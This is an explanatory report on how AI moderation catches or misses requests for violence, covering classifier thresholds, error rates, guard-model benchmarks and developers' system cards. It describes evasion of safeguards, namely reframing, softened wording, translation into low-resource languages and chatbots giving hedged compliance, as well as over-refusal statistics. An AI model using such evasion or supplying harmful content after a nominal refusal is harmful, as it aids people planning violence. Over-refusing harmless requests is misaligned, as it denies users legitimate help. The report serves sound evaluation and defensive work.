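# How well AI moderation catches requests for violence: missed prompts, evasion and expert assessment

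## How chatbots screen for violence, and what counts as a miss

AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, programs that generate text in response to what a user types. Their providers forbid people to use them for planning attacks, building weapons or threatening others. Moderation is how a provider detects, refuses or acts on content that breaks these rules. It combines the chatbot's training to decline some requests, separate programs that label messages and replies, other software that reviews accounts over time, and employees who read some of what the software flags. The provider can then close an account or report its owner to the police.

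People say "the AI missed it" about a breakdown at any of these points. They could be talking about a researcher getting a chatbot to explain how to build a bomb, or a family learning that a company never told the police about a user. The causes and the evidence differ between these problems, and a number that measures one usually can't be used to judge the other.

### One message through the layers

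Suppose a user writes to a chatbot about wanting to hurt the people who work in a certain public building. Three days later, in a separate conversation, the same user asks when the building is busiest.

Trained refusal, the chatbot's learned tendency to decline a request, operates while it composes a reply. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could enable violence, while still discussing violence for factual, historical or educational reasons without operational detail. A model trained this way can also answer in part, try to calm the user, or point to a source of help. But it relies mainly on the current conversation, and in a new conversation the question about the building could come from a delivery driver. To address this, OpenAI has made updates aimed at risk that emerges over time,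 described in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). Even after a firm refusal, the account stays open and the user can rephrase the request.

A moderation classifier is a model, separate from the chatbot, that labels a prompt or reply as allowed or not. Engineers call it a guard model if it is built on a language model. Anthropic compares a classifier for nuclear weapons questions to the one in an email spam filter. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for keeping the guard model separate. Safety training can be superficial, which leaves the chatbot open to jailbreaks (inputs designed to get past a model's safeguards), and retraining a very large model every time a policy changes is slow and expensive.

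If the classifier receives only the latest prompt, a question about a building's busy hours, it will almost certainly let the question pass. More context generally helps. Kang and colleagues tested guard models on code generation and cybersecurity, and nearly all of them did better on whole conversations than on single requests. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes running several classifiers at once during a conversation, each for a different type of harm. When a classifier detects something, Anthropic can add instructions that steer Claude's reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply altogether.

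Another classifier, or the same one used a second time, can check the reply. The advantage of checking the reply is that usable instructions look much the same whatever story the user told to get them. But OpenAI explains in its guide for developers who use its moderation service that when an application displays a reply as the model writes it, the scores arrive only after the model has finished, and by then the user may have read the text. OpenAI also warns that a refusal can trigger a flag because it discusses harmful content. A flagged reply in a log therefore doesn't prove that the chatbot helped anyone.

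Account monitoring, the automated review of a user's activity over time, could connect the two conversations in the example. OpenAI's methods include classifiers, slower reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with known prohibited material. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* also lists reports from users and outsiders. Anthropic uses hierarchical summarization, in which software summarizes individual interactions, then analyses the summaries for concerns about the account as a whole. Anthropic describes it as a tool against cyber misuse and misuse of Claude's ability to operate computers, and does not mention threats of violence. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, weighs how often and how severely a customer's prompts and replies trigger its filters. That customer is often a business with its own users,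 so its record may combine the activity of several people.

Monitoring can send a case to a human reviewer, though it can't undo a reply already given. OpenAI's reviewers look at the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and relevant patterns of behaviour over time, because automated systems may pick up a signal but miss intent or nuance. They can dismiss the case, find a violation or escalate it. Microsoft's reviewers confirm or correct the automated classification, but the company does not do this review for customers it has approved for "modified abuse monitoring". Some products built on these models therefore have no human review by the model's supplier.

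In the last step, the provider decides what to do about the user. It may warn, restrict or ban them, and OpenAI says it also tries to find a banned user's other accounts and block new ones. A referral, or report to the police, requires stronger grounds. OpenAI bans users for breaking its policies but notifies police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others. Under these rules, a user can be banned for violent content without being reported to the police.

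### From text to score, and from score to decision

OpenAI's moderation service returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories, along with a yes-or-no flag. Two of the categories matter most for violence. "Violence" covers content that depicts death, violence or physical injury. "Illicit/violent" covers advice or instructions on committing illicit acts that also refer to violence or to procuring a weapon. In the guide's example, a frame from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence. That result is correct because the frame shows violence, but it is not evidence of anyone's plans. The score measures the model's confidence that the content belongs in the category, not the probability of an attack.

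With a guard model built on a language model, the score takes one extra step. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, set out a standard conversion. The guard model answers with the word "safe" or "unsafe", and before it produces either word it assigns each one a raw value, called a logit and written *z*. The formula turns the two values into a probability:

p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / [exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe)]

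If the two logits are equal, the score is 0.5. If the "unsafe" logit is higher by 1, the score is about 0.73, and if it is higher by 2, about 0.88. The operator picks a threshold, and the system flags everything that scores at or above it. A threshold of 0.8 would flag the item that scores 0.88 and pass the one that scores 0.73, while a threshold of 0.7 would flag both.

Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* advises against a threshold of 0.5 where one type of error is worse than the other, or where the thing sought is rare, and both conditions hold for attack planning. Choosing a threshold is a policy decision. OpenAI tells developers that it plans to keep upgrading the model behind its service, so rules that rely on particular scores may need recalibrating.

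Classifiers also differ in how they learn a policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the traditional method, in which people label thousands of examples under a written policy and a small model learns to reproduce the labels. The model never sees the policy and has to infer it from the examples. For OpenAI's current moderation service, those examples come from de-identified real-world data, expert annotation and targeted synthetic text, according to *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). Anthropic has used a variant for its "constitutional classifiers", generating the training examples from a set of written rules. Such small classifiers are fast and cheap to run, but they have to be retrained when the policy changes.

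The alternative is to give a language model the written policy along with the content and ask for a judgement. The operator can then change the policy by editing a document, and can inspect the model's reasoning. This takes more time and computing power, and it isn't always more accurate. OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still outperform its policy-reading models. OpenAI combines the two methods. For biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers set to catch as much relevant content as possible pass what they flag to a reasoning model. In some recent launches, safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of total computing. Because the reasoning model only examines content the classifiers flag, it can't catch anything they miss.

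### Counting the errors

Four outcomes are possible when a classifier judges a prompt. It can flag a harmful prompt (a true positive, TP) or fail to flag it (a false negative, FN, also called a miss). It can flag a harmless prompt (a false positive, FP) or let it pass (a true negative, TN). Google's machine learning course builds the usual measures from these counts:

- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of harmful prompts that the classifier catches.
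- False negative rate = FN / (TP + FN), the share of harmful prompts that it misses. This equals 1 minus recall.
- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless prompts that it wrongly flags.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged prompts that are truly harmful.

The table applies them to an imaginary classifier that screens 1,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless prompts, first at a high threshold and then at a lower one. The counts are invented to show the arithmetic.

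| | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged (TP) | 700 | 900 |
| Harmful, missed (FN) | 300 | 100 |
| Harmless, flagged (FP) | 100 | 600 |
| Harmless, passed (TN) | 9,900 | 9,400 |
| Recall | 70% | 90% |
| False negative rate | 30% | 10% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 6% |
| Precision | 87.5% | 60% |
| Accuracy (all correct decisions) | 96.4% | 93.6% |

Lowering the threshold catches another 200 harmful prompts but raises 500 more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens to a flagged prompt. The 500 false alarms are a nuisance if they only make answers slightly more cautious, but much worse if each one goes to a human reviewer or leads to a user losing an account. Kang and colleagues found that the guard models they tested tended towards the left-hand column, with precision well above recall.

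Accuracy is misleading on this set because most of the prompts are harmless. It falls in the second column even though misses drop by two thirds, and a classifier that never flagged anything would score 90.9%.

At the higher threshold, the classifier misses 300 harmful prompts, which is 30% of all the harmful prompts but only 2.9% of the 10,200 prompts it lets through. A careless reader could take either percentage for "the miss rate", so the denominator matters. Precision depends on the base rate, which is the share of screened prompts that are harmful. That share is one in 11 here but far smaller in ordinary traffic, so precision is lower there.

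### Why violence is hard to label

All these measures depend on knowing which prompts are harmful, which is often unclear with violence. A thriller writer, a reporter covering a trial, a student of the First World War and a hunter comparing ammunition all use words that also appear in attack planning. It is just as common for a harmful prompt to look innocent. A question about opening hours, a road layout or a chemical's household uses may be innocent or may be part of a plan, and OpenAI acknowledges that a message that seems harmless alone can belong to a more worrying pattern. Users can also disguise a request without any technical skill by reframing it, which means asking for the same content under a different stated purpose.

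Screening for violence is difficult partly because "violent" covers several separate properties. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) distinguish offensive or violent wording, harmful intent, and usable instructions. They gave four language models a written criterion for one property at a time and compared the answers with reference labels derived from another model's scores. The models over-flagged wording, often treating jokes and quotations as violations. On some datasets they frequently missed harmful intent and actionable help. They also tended to confuse intent with instructions. For example, one model marked a question about how to kill a person and escape punishment as violating both criteria, although the question shows intent but contains no instructions. The models are older than those on sale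 in late 2026, so the error rates may have changed, but the distinction applies to any system. In a chat, intent mostly shows in the user's prompts and instructions mostly in the chatbot's replies, and a classifier that is good at detecting one may be poor at detecting the other.

OpenAI's figures for its own moderation model may show a similar pattern. In tests from September 2024, the model scored 0.875 for "violence" and 0.725 for "illicit/violent" on a measure that combines precision and recall across all thresholds, where 1 is perfect. Some of that gap could reflect how common each category was in the test data, which affects this measure.

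People also disagree about which prompts are harmful. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to infer the user's goal from the prompt alone and then label the prompt safe or harmful. Agreement between annotators was moderate, at 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and their labels matched those of the original dataset for only 72% of prompts. Ferrao and colleagues had picked prompts on which a classifier was unsure, so ordinary prompts should produce less disagreement, but moderation systems are most useful on these harder prompts.

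*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) traces disagreement among annotators to three sources. Some disagreements come from mistakes, as when an annotator judges the prompt after being asked to judge the reply. Others come from gaps in the policy, which may not settle whether a reply counts as a refusal if it declines to answer but then shows the user how to search for the answer. The rest reflect differences in values. More careful annotators would fix the mistakes, and a better policy would close some of the gaps, but further checking would not make people with different values agree.

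Zhang and colleagues had five annotators label 200 examples. Pairs of annotators agreed 83% of the time on whether a text contained usable instructions, compared with 71% on harmful intent and 70% on wording. The sample was small and weighted towards awkward cases, but the results suggest that claims about what a reply contained are more reliable than claims about what a user meant.

A published miss rate also depends on how strictly "unsafe" is defined. Ding and colleagues sorted prompts into five levels of severity and set three thresholds for counting them as unsafe. The strict rule counts everything above "benign" and the loose rule counts only the top two levels, so a low-severity prompt that gets through is a miss under the strict rule and a correct decision under the loose one. They also ran a guard model called Qwen3Guard at its own strict and loose settings on existing test sets.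 On one set, the loose setting had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 81, against 64 for the strict setting. On another, the strict setting scored higher, 86 to 82. In each case, the better setting was the one closer to the test set's own labels.

### Four different failures

One kind of miss is a reply that supplies content the chatbot should have withheld. This includes hedged compliance, in which a reply opens with a refusal or a warning and then gives the content anyway. Outsiders can count these replies because anyone with an account can send prompts and read the responses.

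A classifier fails to flag a harmful prompt or reply when it scores it below the threshold. The chatbot may still refuse, so the user may notice nothing, but the provider loses a signal of harmful use. In other cases, the chatbot answers and the classifier flags the exchange. Researchers can measure missed flags directly when a company publishes a classifier or offers it as a service. Classifiers inside consumer chatbots are much harder to test from outside, because a user who gets no answer usually can't tell which layer was responsible.

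*The account is not noticed.* This kind of miss is counted per user. A classifier may correctly pass each of a user's fifty messages, even though someone who read all fifty would worry about that user. A banned user may also return under another name. Most of the evidence is in the provider's own records.

*The flag is not acted on.* The software flags the case, but a reviewer dismisses it, or the company bans the user and tells nobody. This failure concerns staffing, judgement and written criteria, and it can happen even when the classifier's recall is 100%.

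A case from Canada shows why failures to detect an account should be counted separately from failures to act on one. After the attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote to the country's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). According to the letter, OpenAI's automated system had detected the perpetrator's ChatGPT account by June 2025, human reviewers had examined it, and the company had banned it. OpenAI did not refer the account to the police because it saw no credible and imminent planning that met its standard at the time. It later changed its criteria, and O'Leary wrote that it would refer the account under the new ones. By O'Leary's description, the system caught this account, and the dispute is over whether OpenAI did enough in response. O'Leary also disclosed a second account, which OpenAI did not detect until after the perpetrator's name became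 public.

The letter does not describe how ChatGPT replied to the perpetrator, so it does not show whether the model answered something it should have refused. OpenAI also promised to periodically reassess the thresholds in its automated detection systems. That may well be worth doing, but a lower threshold would not have changed the June 2025 decision, because the system had already flagged the account.

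## Tests of moderation classifiers on labelled prompts

Most public evidence about moderation classifiers comes from test sets. Researchers collect prompts, have people or language models label each one as harmful or harmless, run a classifier on them and count how often it disagrees with the labels. The method is cheap, anyone can repeat it, and every classifier is tested on the same prompts. But the choice of prompts, the policy behind the labels and the classifier's threshold can change the miss rate as much as switching to a different classifier.

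### One guard model, two miss rates

Llama Guard 3, a guard model that Meta released in 2024, missed 2.1% of the harmful prompts in one public test set and 50% in another. Both figures come from *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which tested a range of guard models on six public sets of prompts. The table shows Llama Guard 3, WildGuard (a 2024 model from the research institute Allen AI) and the paper's own model, also called ExpGuard. Each cell gives the share of harmful prompts missed, then the share of harmless prompts wrongly flagged.

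| Test set | Size | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard | ExpGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 239, all harmful | 2.1% / – | 1.3% / – | 1.3% / – |
| XSTest | 450 | 18.0% / 3.2% | 9.0% / 1.2% | 1.5% / 10.8% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,680 | 21.1% / 9.3% | 4.2% / 30.6% | 5.2% / 22.9% |
| WildGuardTest | 1,725 | 34.6% / 3.8% | 14.9% / 5.4% | 16.3% / 8.8% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 1,964 | 34.9% / 6.5% | 8.2% / 41.2% | 13.0% / 24.5% |
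| ToxicChat | 2,853 | 50.0% / 5.1% | 8.8% / 9.7% | 11.9% / 7.1% |

Llama Guard 3 had a miss rate of 2.1% on HarmBench, or five prompts, and 50% on ToxicChat. HarmBench is the easier test because it was designed to check whether chatbots refuse harmful requests, and most of its prompts ask openly for something harmful. ToxicChat contains messages from real users of the chatbot Vicuna. Its annotators looked for toxic intent, including subtle or indirect forms and attempts to jailbreak the chatbot. Llama Guard 3 uses its own list of hazards, so some of its misses on ToxicChat may be prompts that its policy was never meant to cover.

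Whether HarmBench is easier than ToxicChat depends on the classifier. ShieldGemma, a Google guard model from 2024, missed 56.9% of the HarmBench prompts but only 10% of the harmful prompts in OpenAI's set.

The results also depend on the threshold at which each model flags a prompt. On most of these sets WildGuard looks far better than Llama Guard 3, but on Aegis 2.0 it also flags 41% of the harmless prompts. Choi and colleagues reran the comparison with every model's threshold set so that it flagged only 1% of harmless prompts. Across the five sets that contain harmless prompts, Llama Guard 3's average miss rate rose from 32% to 52%, and WildGuard's rose from 9% to 55%. Much of WildGuard's advantage therefore came from flagging more prompts overall, including harmless ones. ExpGuard still leads at the stricter setting, but its average miss rate rises from 10% to 42%.

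Commercial moderation services did much worse on some sets. OpenAI's service had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 9.6 out of 100 on HarmBench. Since every prompt there is harmful, that score means it caught about 5% of them. However, Choi and colleagues describe the service using a 2023 paper, whose published test set covers sexual content, hate, violence, harassment and self-harm but has no category for criminal instructions. The result is probably a poor guide to OpenAI's current model, which has such a category.

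The authors also built a test set of 2,275 items on finance, medicine and law whose harm is only apparent to someone who knows the jargon. Llama Guard 3 missed 42% of the harmful prompts, WildGuard 25% and ExpGuard 10.5%. ExpGuard should do well here, because the same process produced its training data. These are not violence prompts, but technical vocabulary could plausibly hide a weapons question from a general-purpose guard in the same way. The set also has fewer ambiguous items than real traffic, because three language models proposed a category for each item and the authors discarded the 4.8% on which no two agreed.

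### Nineteen guards on the same rules

Kang and colleagues tried to fix mismatched policies by starting from written rules. They extracted more than 1,000 rules from over 150 policy documents, used language models with loose restraints to write items that broke each rule, and then had each item rewritten as a harmless version on the same topic. This pairing makes it hard for a classifier to succeed by spotting sensitive words.

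Researchers tested 19 guard models and services on labelled prompts. On social media rules, average precision was 0.701 and average recall was 0.479, so the guards missed just over half of the violations on average. Detection rates varied widely on items about messaging and posting platforms. WildGuard caught 85% of violations, Meta's newer Llama Guard 4 caught 55%, Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail 28%, OpenAI's newer moderation service 15% and Microsoft's Azure Content Safety 13%.

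High recall again came with false positives. The set contains roughly equal numbers of safe and unsafe items, so false positive rates can be estimated from the published recall and F1 scores. By this estimate, WildGuard flagged around 40% of the harmless items on those platforms, and Llama Guard 4 around 20%.

These figures cover everything the platforms forbid, so none of them is a miss rate for violence. Guards do much better on some subjects than others. Under Instagram's rules, the average F1 score was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for misrepresenting one's identity. A guard that wasn't designed to detect impersonation will score badly overall even if it is good at recognising threats.

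A newer or larger model is not always better at a particular job. The average F1 score of the Llama Guard series on Instagram's rules rose from 0.294 to 0.605 over four versions, but its score for hate speech peaked in the third version and then slipped. The smallest version of Llama Guard 3 had a higher average score across all eight subject areas than a version eight times its size.

### How bluntly the request is worded

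Recent guard models make almost no errors on the simplest test sets. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) compared six of them with their own much smaller model. Five of the six had F1 scores of 98 or more on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of unambiguous harmful prompts, and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard scored 100 on HarmBench. But Qwen3Guard scored 69 on OpenAI's set, and Llama Guard 4 scored 97 on HarmBench and 71 on Aegis 2.0.

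Some of that spread comes from how explicit each prompt's purpose is. The most direct evidence is in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026). Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public sets and produced versions of each at three levels of bluntness. Language models and two human annotators checked that all versions of a request had the same aim. Karne set every guard's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from real conversations, and sent the requests to a chatbot, Google's Gemma 4, to see which it would answer. The last column of the table shows how many of the answered requests each guard caught at the least blunt level.

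| Guard model | Flagged, indirect | Flagged, direct | Flagged, blunt | Flagged among indirect requests the chatbot answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% | 55% |

Gemma answered 12 of the 647 requests when they were worded most bluntly and 340 when they were worded least bluntly. The guards were therefore weakest on the wording that Gemma was most likely to answer. The overall miss rate understates this problem for a provider, because a guard prevents little by catching requests that the chatbot would have refused anyway.

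Karne graded the answers against the original requests to test whether the softened requests were milder ones that the chatbot was right to answer. Two automated graders both found at least one harmful answer for 86% of the requests that Gemma refused when blunt and answered when softened. Human annotators rated nearly all of the answers harmful.

Karne tested pairs of guards that flagged a request whenever either member did. No pair beat the best single guard when both were held to a 1% false-alarm rate. Fifteen of the 21 possible pairs missed the same requests more often than they would have if their errors were independent, so multiplying two guards' miss rates can underestimate how often both miss a request.

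Retraining may fix this weakness. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests at every level of bluntness, and its recall on the requests Gemma would answer rose from 24% to 89%. The experiment covered many kinds of harm, and the pattern held for each. The experiment did not include large providers' private classifiers, and some of those companies may already train for this.

### Prompts unlike the training data

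A guard model may also do well on a test set because it saw similar or identical prompts in training. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared ten guard models on public prompts and on 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% (plus or minus about eight points) on the new ones. The accuracy of one of IBM's Granite Guardian models fell by only 6.5 points.

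Young suggests that public test prompts may have leaked into the training data. That is possible, but many of the new prompts also put harmful requests into the language of business or research, which could have made them harder even for a guard that had never seen any of the test material. The study can't separate the two explanations. Its prompt counts for each source also add up to 1,545, while the stated total is 1,445.

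In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) trained the same guard design separately on three datasets and tested each version on all three. On ToxicChat's test prompts, the version trained on ToxicChat had an F1 score of 83.7, while the version trained on WildGuard's data scored 69.3. On WildGuard's test prompts, the version trained on WildGuard's data scored 88.9 and the one trained on ToxicChat scored 73.8. Familiarity with a dataset's style and labelling raised the F1 score by 14 or 15 points.

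Scores on public test sets may overstate or understate how well a commercial chatbot's moderation works. A developer's high score may not carry over to new kinds of request. But if a provider trains a classifier on its own users' messages, the classifier may catch a larger share of those users' harmful requests than of the prompts in an academic test.

### Weapons, and languages other than English

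Published results for weapons alone are scarce, and the samples are small. *SalamahBench* (2026), a set of safety tests in Arabic, includes 63 unsafe chatbot replies about indiscriminate weapons. Qwen3Guard caught 87% of them, Llama Guard 4 caught 33%, and the multilingual classifier PolyGuard (unrelated to Kang and colleagues' test set of a similar name) caught 9.5%. The 95% intervals are wide because there are so few replies, but those for Qwen3Guard (77% to 93%) and Llama Guard 4 (23% to 46%) don't overlap. A majority vote of the three classifiers caught only 37%, because the two weaker ones could outvote the strongest.

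PolyGuard missed nine in ten unsafe replies in the same category. Its accuracy was still 52.5%, mostly because it passed nearly every reply and so classified most of the harmless ones correctly.

Developers now advertise guard models that cover many languages, such as PolyGuard with 17 and Qwen3Guard with 119. According to the review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), the data behind such models rely substantially on machine translations of English examples. This can lead a guard to miss harmful prompts or flag harmless ones. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a developer's account of building a multilingual guard, reports that in early tests the guard missed harmful prompts far more often in translation than in English. The developers then translated only the harmful half of their training data, and the guard learned to treat any non-Latin script as a sign of harm. It rated the Chinese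 for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. The developers fixed this by balancing harmful and harmless examples in every language.

Chatbots also refuse harmful prompts less reliably outside English, though the size of the gap varies widely between studies. The review describes a 2023 experiment in which translating harmful prompts into languages with little training data raised the rate of successful evasion from under 1% to 79%. A more recent test of chatbots, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), found that safeguards tended to be only slightly weaker outside English, with differences between types of harm. The two studies used different models, languages and prompts, so they don't establish how much of the gap has closed. An English miss rate is weak evidence of how likely moderation is to miss a prompt written in Arabic or Somali.

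### General caution in place of the written rule

Zhang and colleagues tested four language models with a written moderation policy that had separate rules for wording, intent and usable instructions. The models often failed to apply the policy.

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two strongest models, caught at least 92% of unsafe items in each of the four datasets with the original labels, which group all kinds of harm together. Under the rule about usable instructions, both caught only 20% of the violations in a set of social media posts. Their accuracy on that test was still 97% or 98%, because very few posts contained any instructions.

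The more revealing test used texts for which two rules required opposite answers, such as a threat that contains no instructions. On ToxicChat, the four models gave the right answer under both the intent rule and the instructions rule in only 6% to 17% of such cases. Random guessing would get both right 25% of the time. The models did worse because they tended to give the same verdict under both rules. One of them, Llama 3.1, classified a user's question about which piracy websites to avoid as usable instructions for piracy.

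The study's reference labels call for some caution because they came from another model's scores. However, the majority view of its five human annotators matched those labels 98% of the time on instructions and 84% on intent, so the finding about instructions seems fairly reliable. It means a provider can write a narrow, sensible policy and still end up with a system that reacts to how alarming a message seems overall.

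### When the label is wrong

In these tests, every disagreement with a label counts as a classifier error, even if the label is wrong. Zaratiana and colleagues reviewed a sample of their model's apparent errors on five prompt sets and concluded that a substantial share were due to incorrect labels.

Some prompts labelled "safe" were unsafe. One user asked for help finding a hit man, and another wanted to put something in a person's food or drink without arousing suspicion. The model flagged both, and both counted as false positives. Other prompts were labelled "unsafe" for no obvious reason, including a question about how to "wipe out the competition", a request for a fictional hobbit's driving licence number and the sentence "Are you doing well today?" The last came from a longer conversation, and the annotators were probably reacting to the rest of it. In OpenAI's set, all of the supposed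 misses that the team examined were prompts in which people described their own injuries or self-harm, and whether that counts as unsafe depends on the policy.

The researchers were evaluating their own model, and they don't report how many of its apparent errors they attributed to bad labels. They also found real failures, in which the model flagged innocent phrases because of a word such as "punish" or "burn" and passed harmful requests embedded in long fictional stories. Still, their examples of bad labels are convincing, and such labels limit how precisely these scores can be interpreted. Even a perfect classifier would appear to make mistakes on a mislabelled set, so a difference of one or two points between good classifiers may only reflect which of them shares the annotators' errors.

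### Harmless prompts with violent words

Some harmless questions sound violent, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, how to shoot a portrait or how a historical assassination was carried out. XSTest, a widely used test of over-caution, contains 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, alongside 200 unsafe prompts. In Choi and colleagues' results, WildGuard wrongly flagged three of the harmless prompts, Llama Guard 3 flagged eight and ExpGuard flagged 27. The more defensive of two NVIDIA guards flagged 88, over a third.

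WildGuard's good result came with more missed prompts. It missed 18 of the 200 unsafe prompts, while ExpGuard missed three. Which guard is better depends on what the provider does with flagged prompts.

Newer models still have this problem. In *Exstill* (2026), a developer compared its own guard with several competitors in English and five other languages. On one of the two measures of false alarms, the developer's guard flagged 9.8% of harmless items, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and two sizes of Qwen3Guard flagged between 17.8% and 29.2%. The developer's guard raised less than half as many false alarms as the larger Qwen3Guard, yet their F1 scores for detecting harm were within one point of each other. Someone else needs to repeat the comparison, because the developer was testing its own product. But it illustrates why a single combined score is not enough for a court that wants to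 know how many innocent users a system would flag.

### From a test set to live traffic

These tests are useful for comparing classifiers on the same items and for finding blind spots. For example, a provider with many Arabic-speaking users could use *SalamahBench* to see which guards to avoid. The tests are less suited to estimating how much a deployed chatbot misses, mainly because harmful requests are much rarer in real use than in the tests.

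Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 seeks help with violence, and that a classifier catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of everything else. These figures are invented, though few of the guards above do so well. Out of a million prompts, the classifier would catch 90 harmful ones and raise 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. A provider that sends flags to human reviewers would find this nearly unworkable. It would probably raise the threshold and accept more misses, or pass the flagged prompts to a second, slower system. Outsiders generally don't know which threshold a provider has chosen, and the results at a 1% false alarm rate show how much that choice matters.

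Many live applications search for relevant documents and attach them to the user's question before a model reads it. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) found that these documents changed between 3% and 24% of guard models' verdicts on queries. On average, 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable of the guards when checking queries, but the most stable of the Llama Guard models when checking replies.

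The replies in public test sets are also becoming outdated. One popular set uses answers from Alpaca, a small chatbot from 2023. When Choi and colleagues trained their guard on replies from a more capable chatbot, it improved on their own specialist test but got worse on the public ones. They attribute this to the older or smaller models used to build the public sets. A guard tuned for those sets may therefore be slightly worse at judging what a modern chatbot writes.

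Even a provider would find it hard to measure its classifier's miss rate on live traffic. It would have to label a random sample of messages, including those that no system had flagged. If one message in 10,000 were harmful, a sample of 100,000 would contain about ten harmful messages. If the classifier caught eight of the ten, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate would still run from about 3% to 56%.

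## Developers' own safety evaluations

Before releasing a model, the main developers test how it answers harmful requests and publish the results in a system card, a report on the model's abilities, risks and safeguards. Unlike the guard-model comparisons, these tests grade the chatbot's reply, so a harmful request counts as a failure only if the reply breaks the developer's rules. The developer chooses the prompts, the grading rules and which safeguards to leave on, and each choice affects the percentage reported in the card.

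### How a reply becomes a score

Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 describes two kinds of test. In the first, the company sends single harmful messages from 16 policy areas in seven languages and reports a "harmless response rate", the share of replies that did not facilitate the requested harm. Replies that steer the user towards something safe also pass, so this is not strictly a refusal rate. It also doesn't measure detection, because if a user announces an attack and the chatbot gives no help, the reply passes even if nobody at the company learns of the conversation.

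The second kind tests whole conversations. Anthropic's policy experts describe a simulated user's persona, goals and tactics for drawing the model gradually towards harm, and another Claude model plays that user. The "appropriate response rate" is the share of conversations in which the tested model behaved appropriately throughout, so one bad reply fails the whole conversation. Each risk area has its own grading rubric, and Anthropic warns against comparing scores between areas.

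Much of the grading is automated. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of an earlier card, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that most of the card's results came from Claude evaluating Claude. Automated grading is probably unavoidable with this many replies, but a grader from the same model family may miss the same problems as the tested model. Anthropic's policy experts also read transcripts from each area and should catch some of these errors.

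Anthropic runs the tests in two setups. The first uses the API, the interface for other companies' software, with no system prompt (the standing instructions a product gives its model). The second adds the system prompt from claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer product. Neither includes the real-time classifiers or the later monitoring and investigation that Anthropic applies to real users, so even the claude.ai figure does not reflect all of the product's safeguards.

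OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on a different kind of test set, "Production Benchmarks", made up of conversations representing difficult examples from real use. The main metric is the "safe completion rate", the share of cases in which the model's reply and actions stay within OpenAI's policies. OpenAI runs these tests without its system-level safeguards because it wants the model's own behaviour to meet its standard before those safeguards are applied.

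Google publishes less. Its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, from February 2026, before Gemini 4, reports a change of +0.10% from Gemini 3.0 Pro on an automated measure called "Text to Text Safety". The card doesn't give the starting rate, so a reader can't tell whether either model fails on one harmful request in ten or one in a thousand. The measure also covers Google's content policies generally, with no separate result for weapons or attack planning.

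### The results from late 2026

The table gives Anthropic's overall results for single messages. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects that the model declined to answer.

| Model | Harmless response rate, API | Harmless response rate, claude.ai | Over-refusal rate, API | Over-refusal rate, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
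| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

Fable 5.1 failed on 5.33% of the harmful prompts on the API and 0.47% with the claude.ai system prompt, which alone accounts for the elevenfold difference. Opus 5 did better than Fable 5.1 on the API but worse on claude.ai. Applying these figures to a real case therefore requires knowing which product the person used. Another company's app built on the same model may have a weaker system prompt than claude.ai, or none.

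These rates combine all 16 policy areas, and none is specific to violence. Anthropic says targeted violence accounted for a small part of Fable 5.1's shortfall against Opus 5 on the API, while questions about illegal drugs accounted for most of it. The typical failing reply hedged but still gave practical detail related to the request, though not exactly what the user had asked for. Many of these replies also discouraged the user, but Anthropic counted them as failures because it grades this test conservatively.

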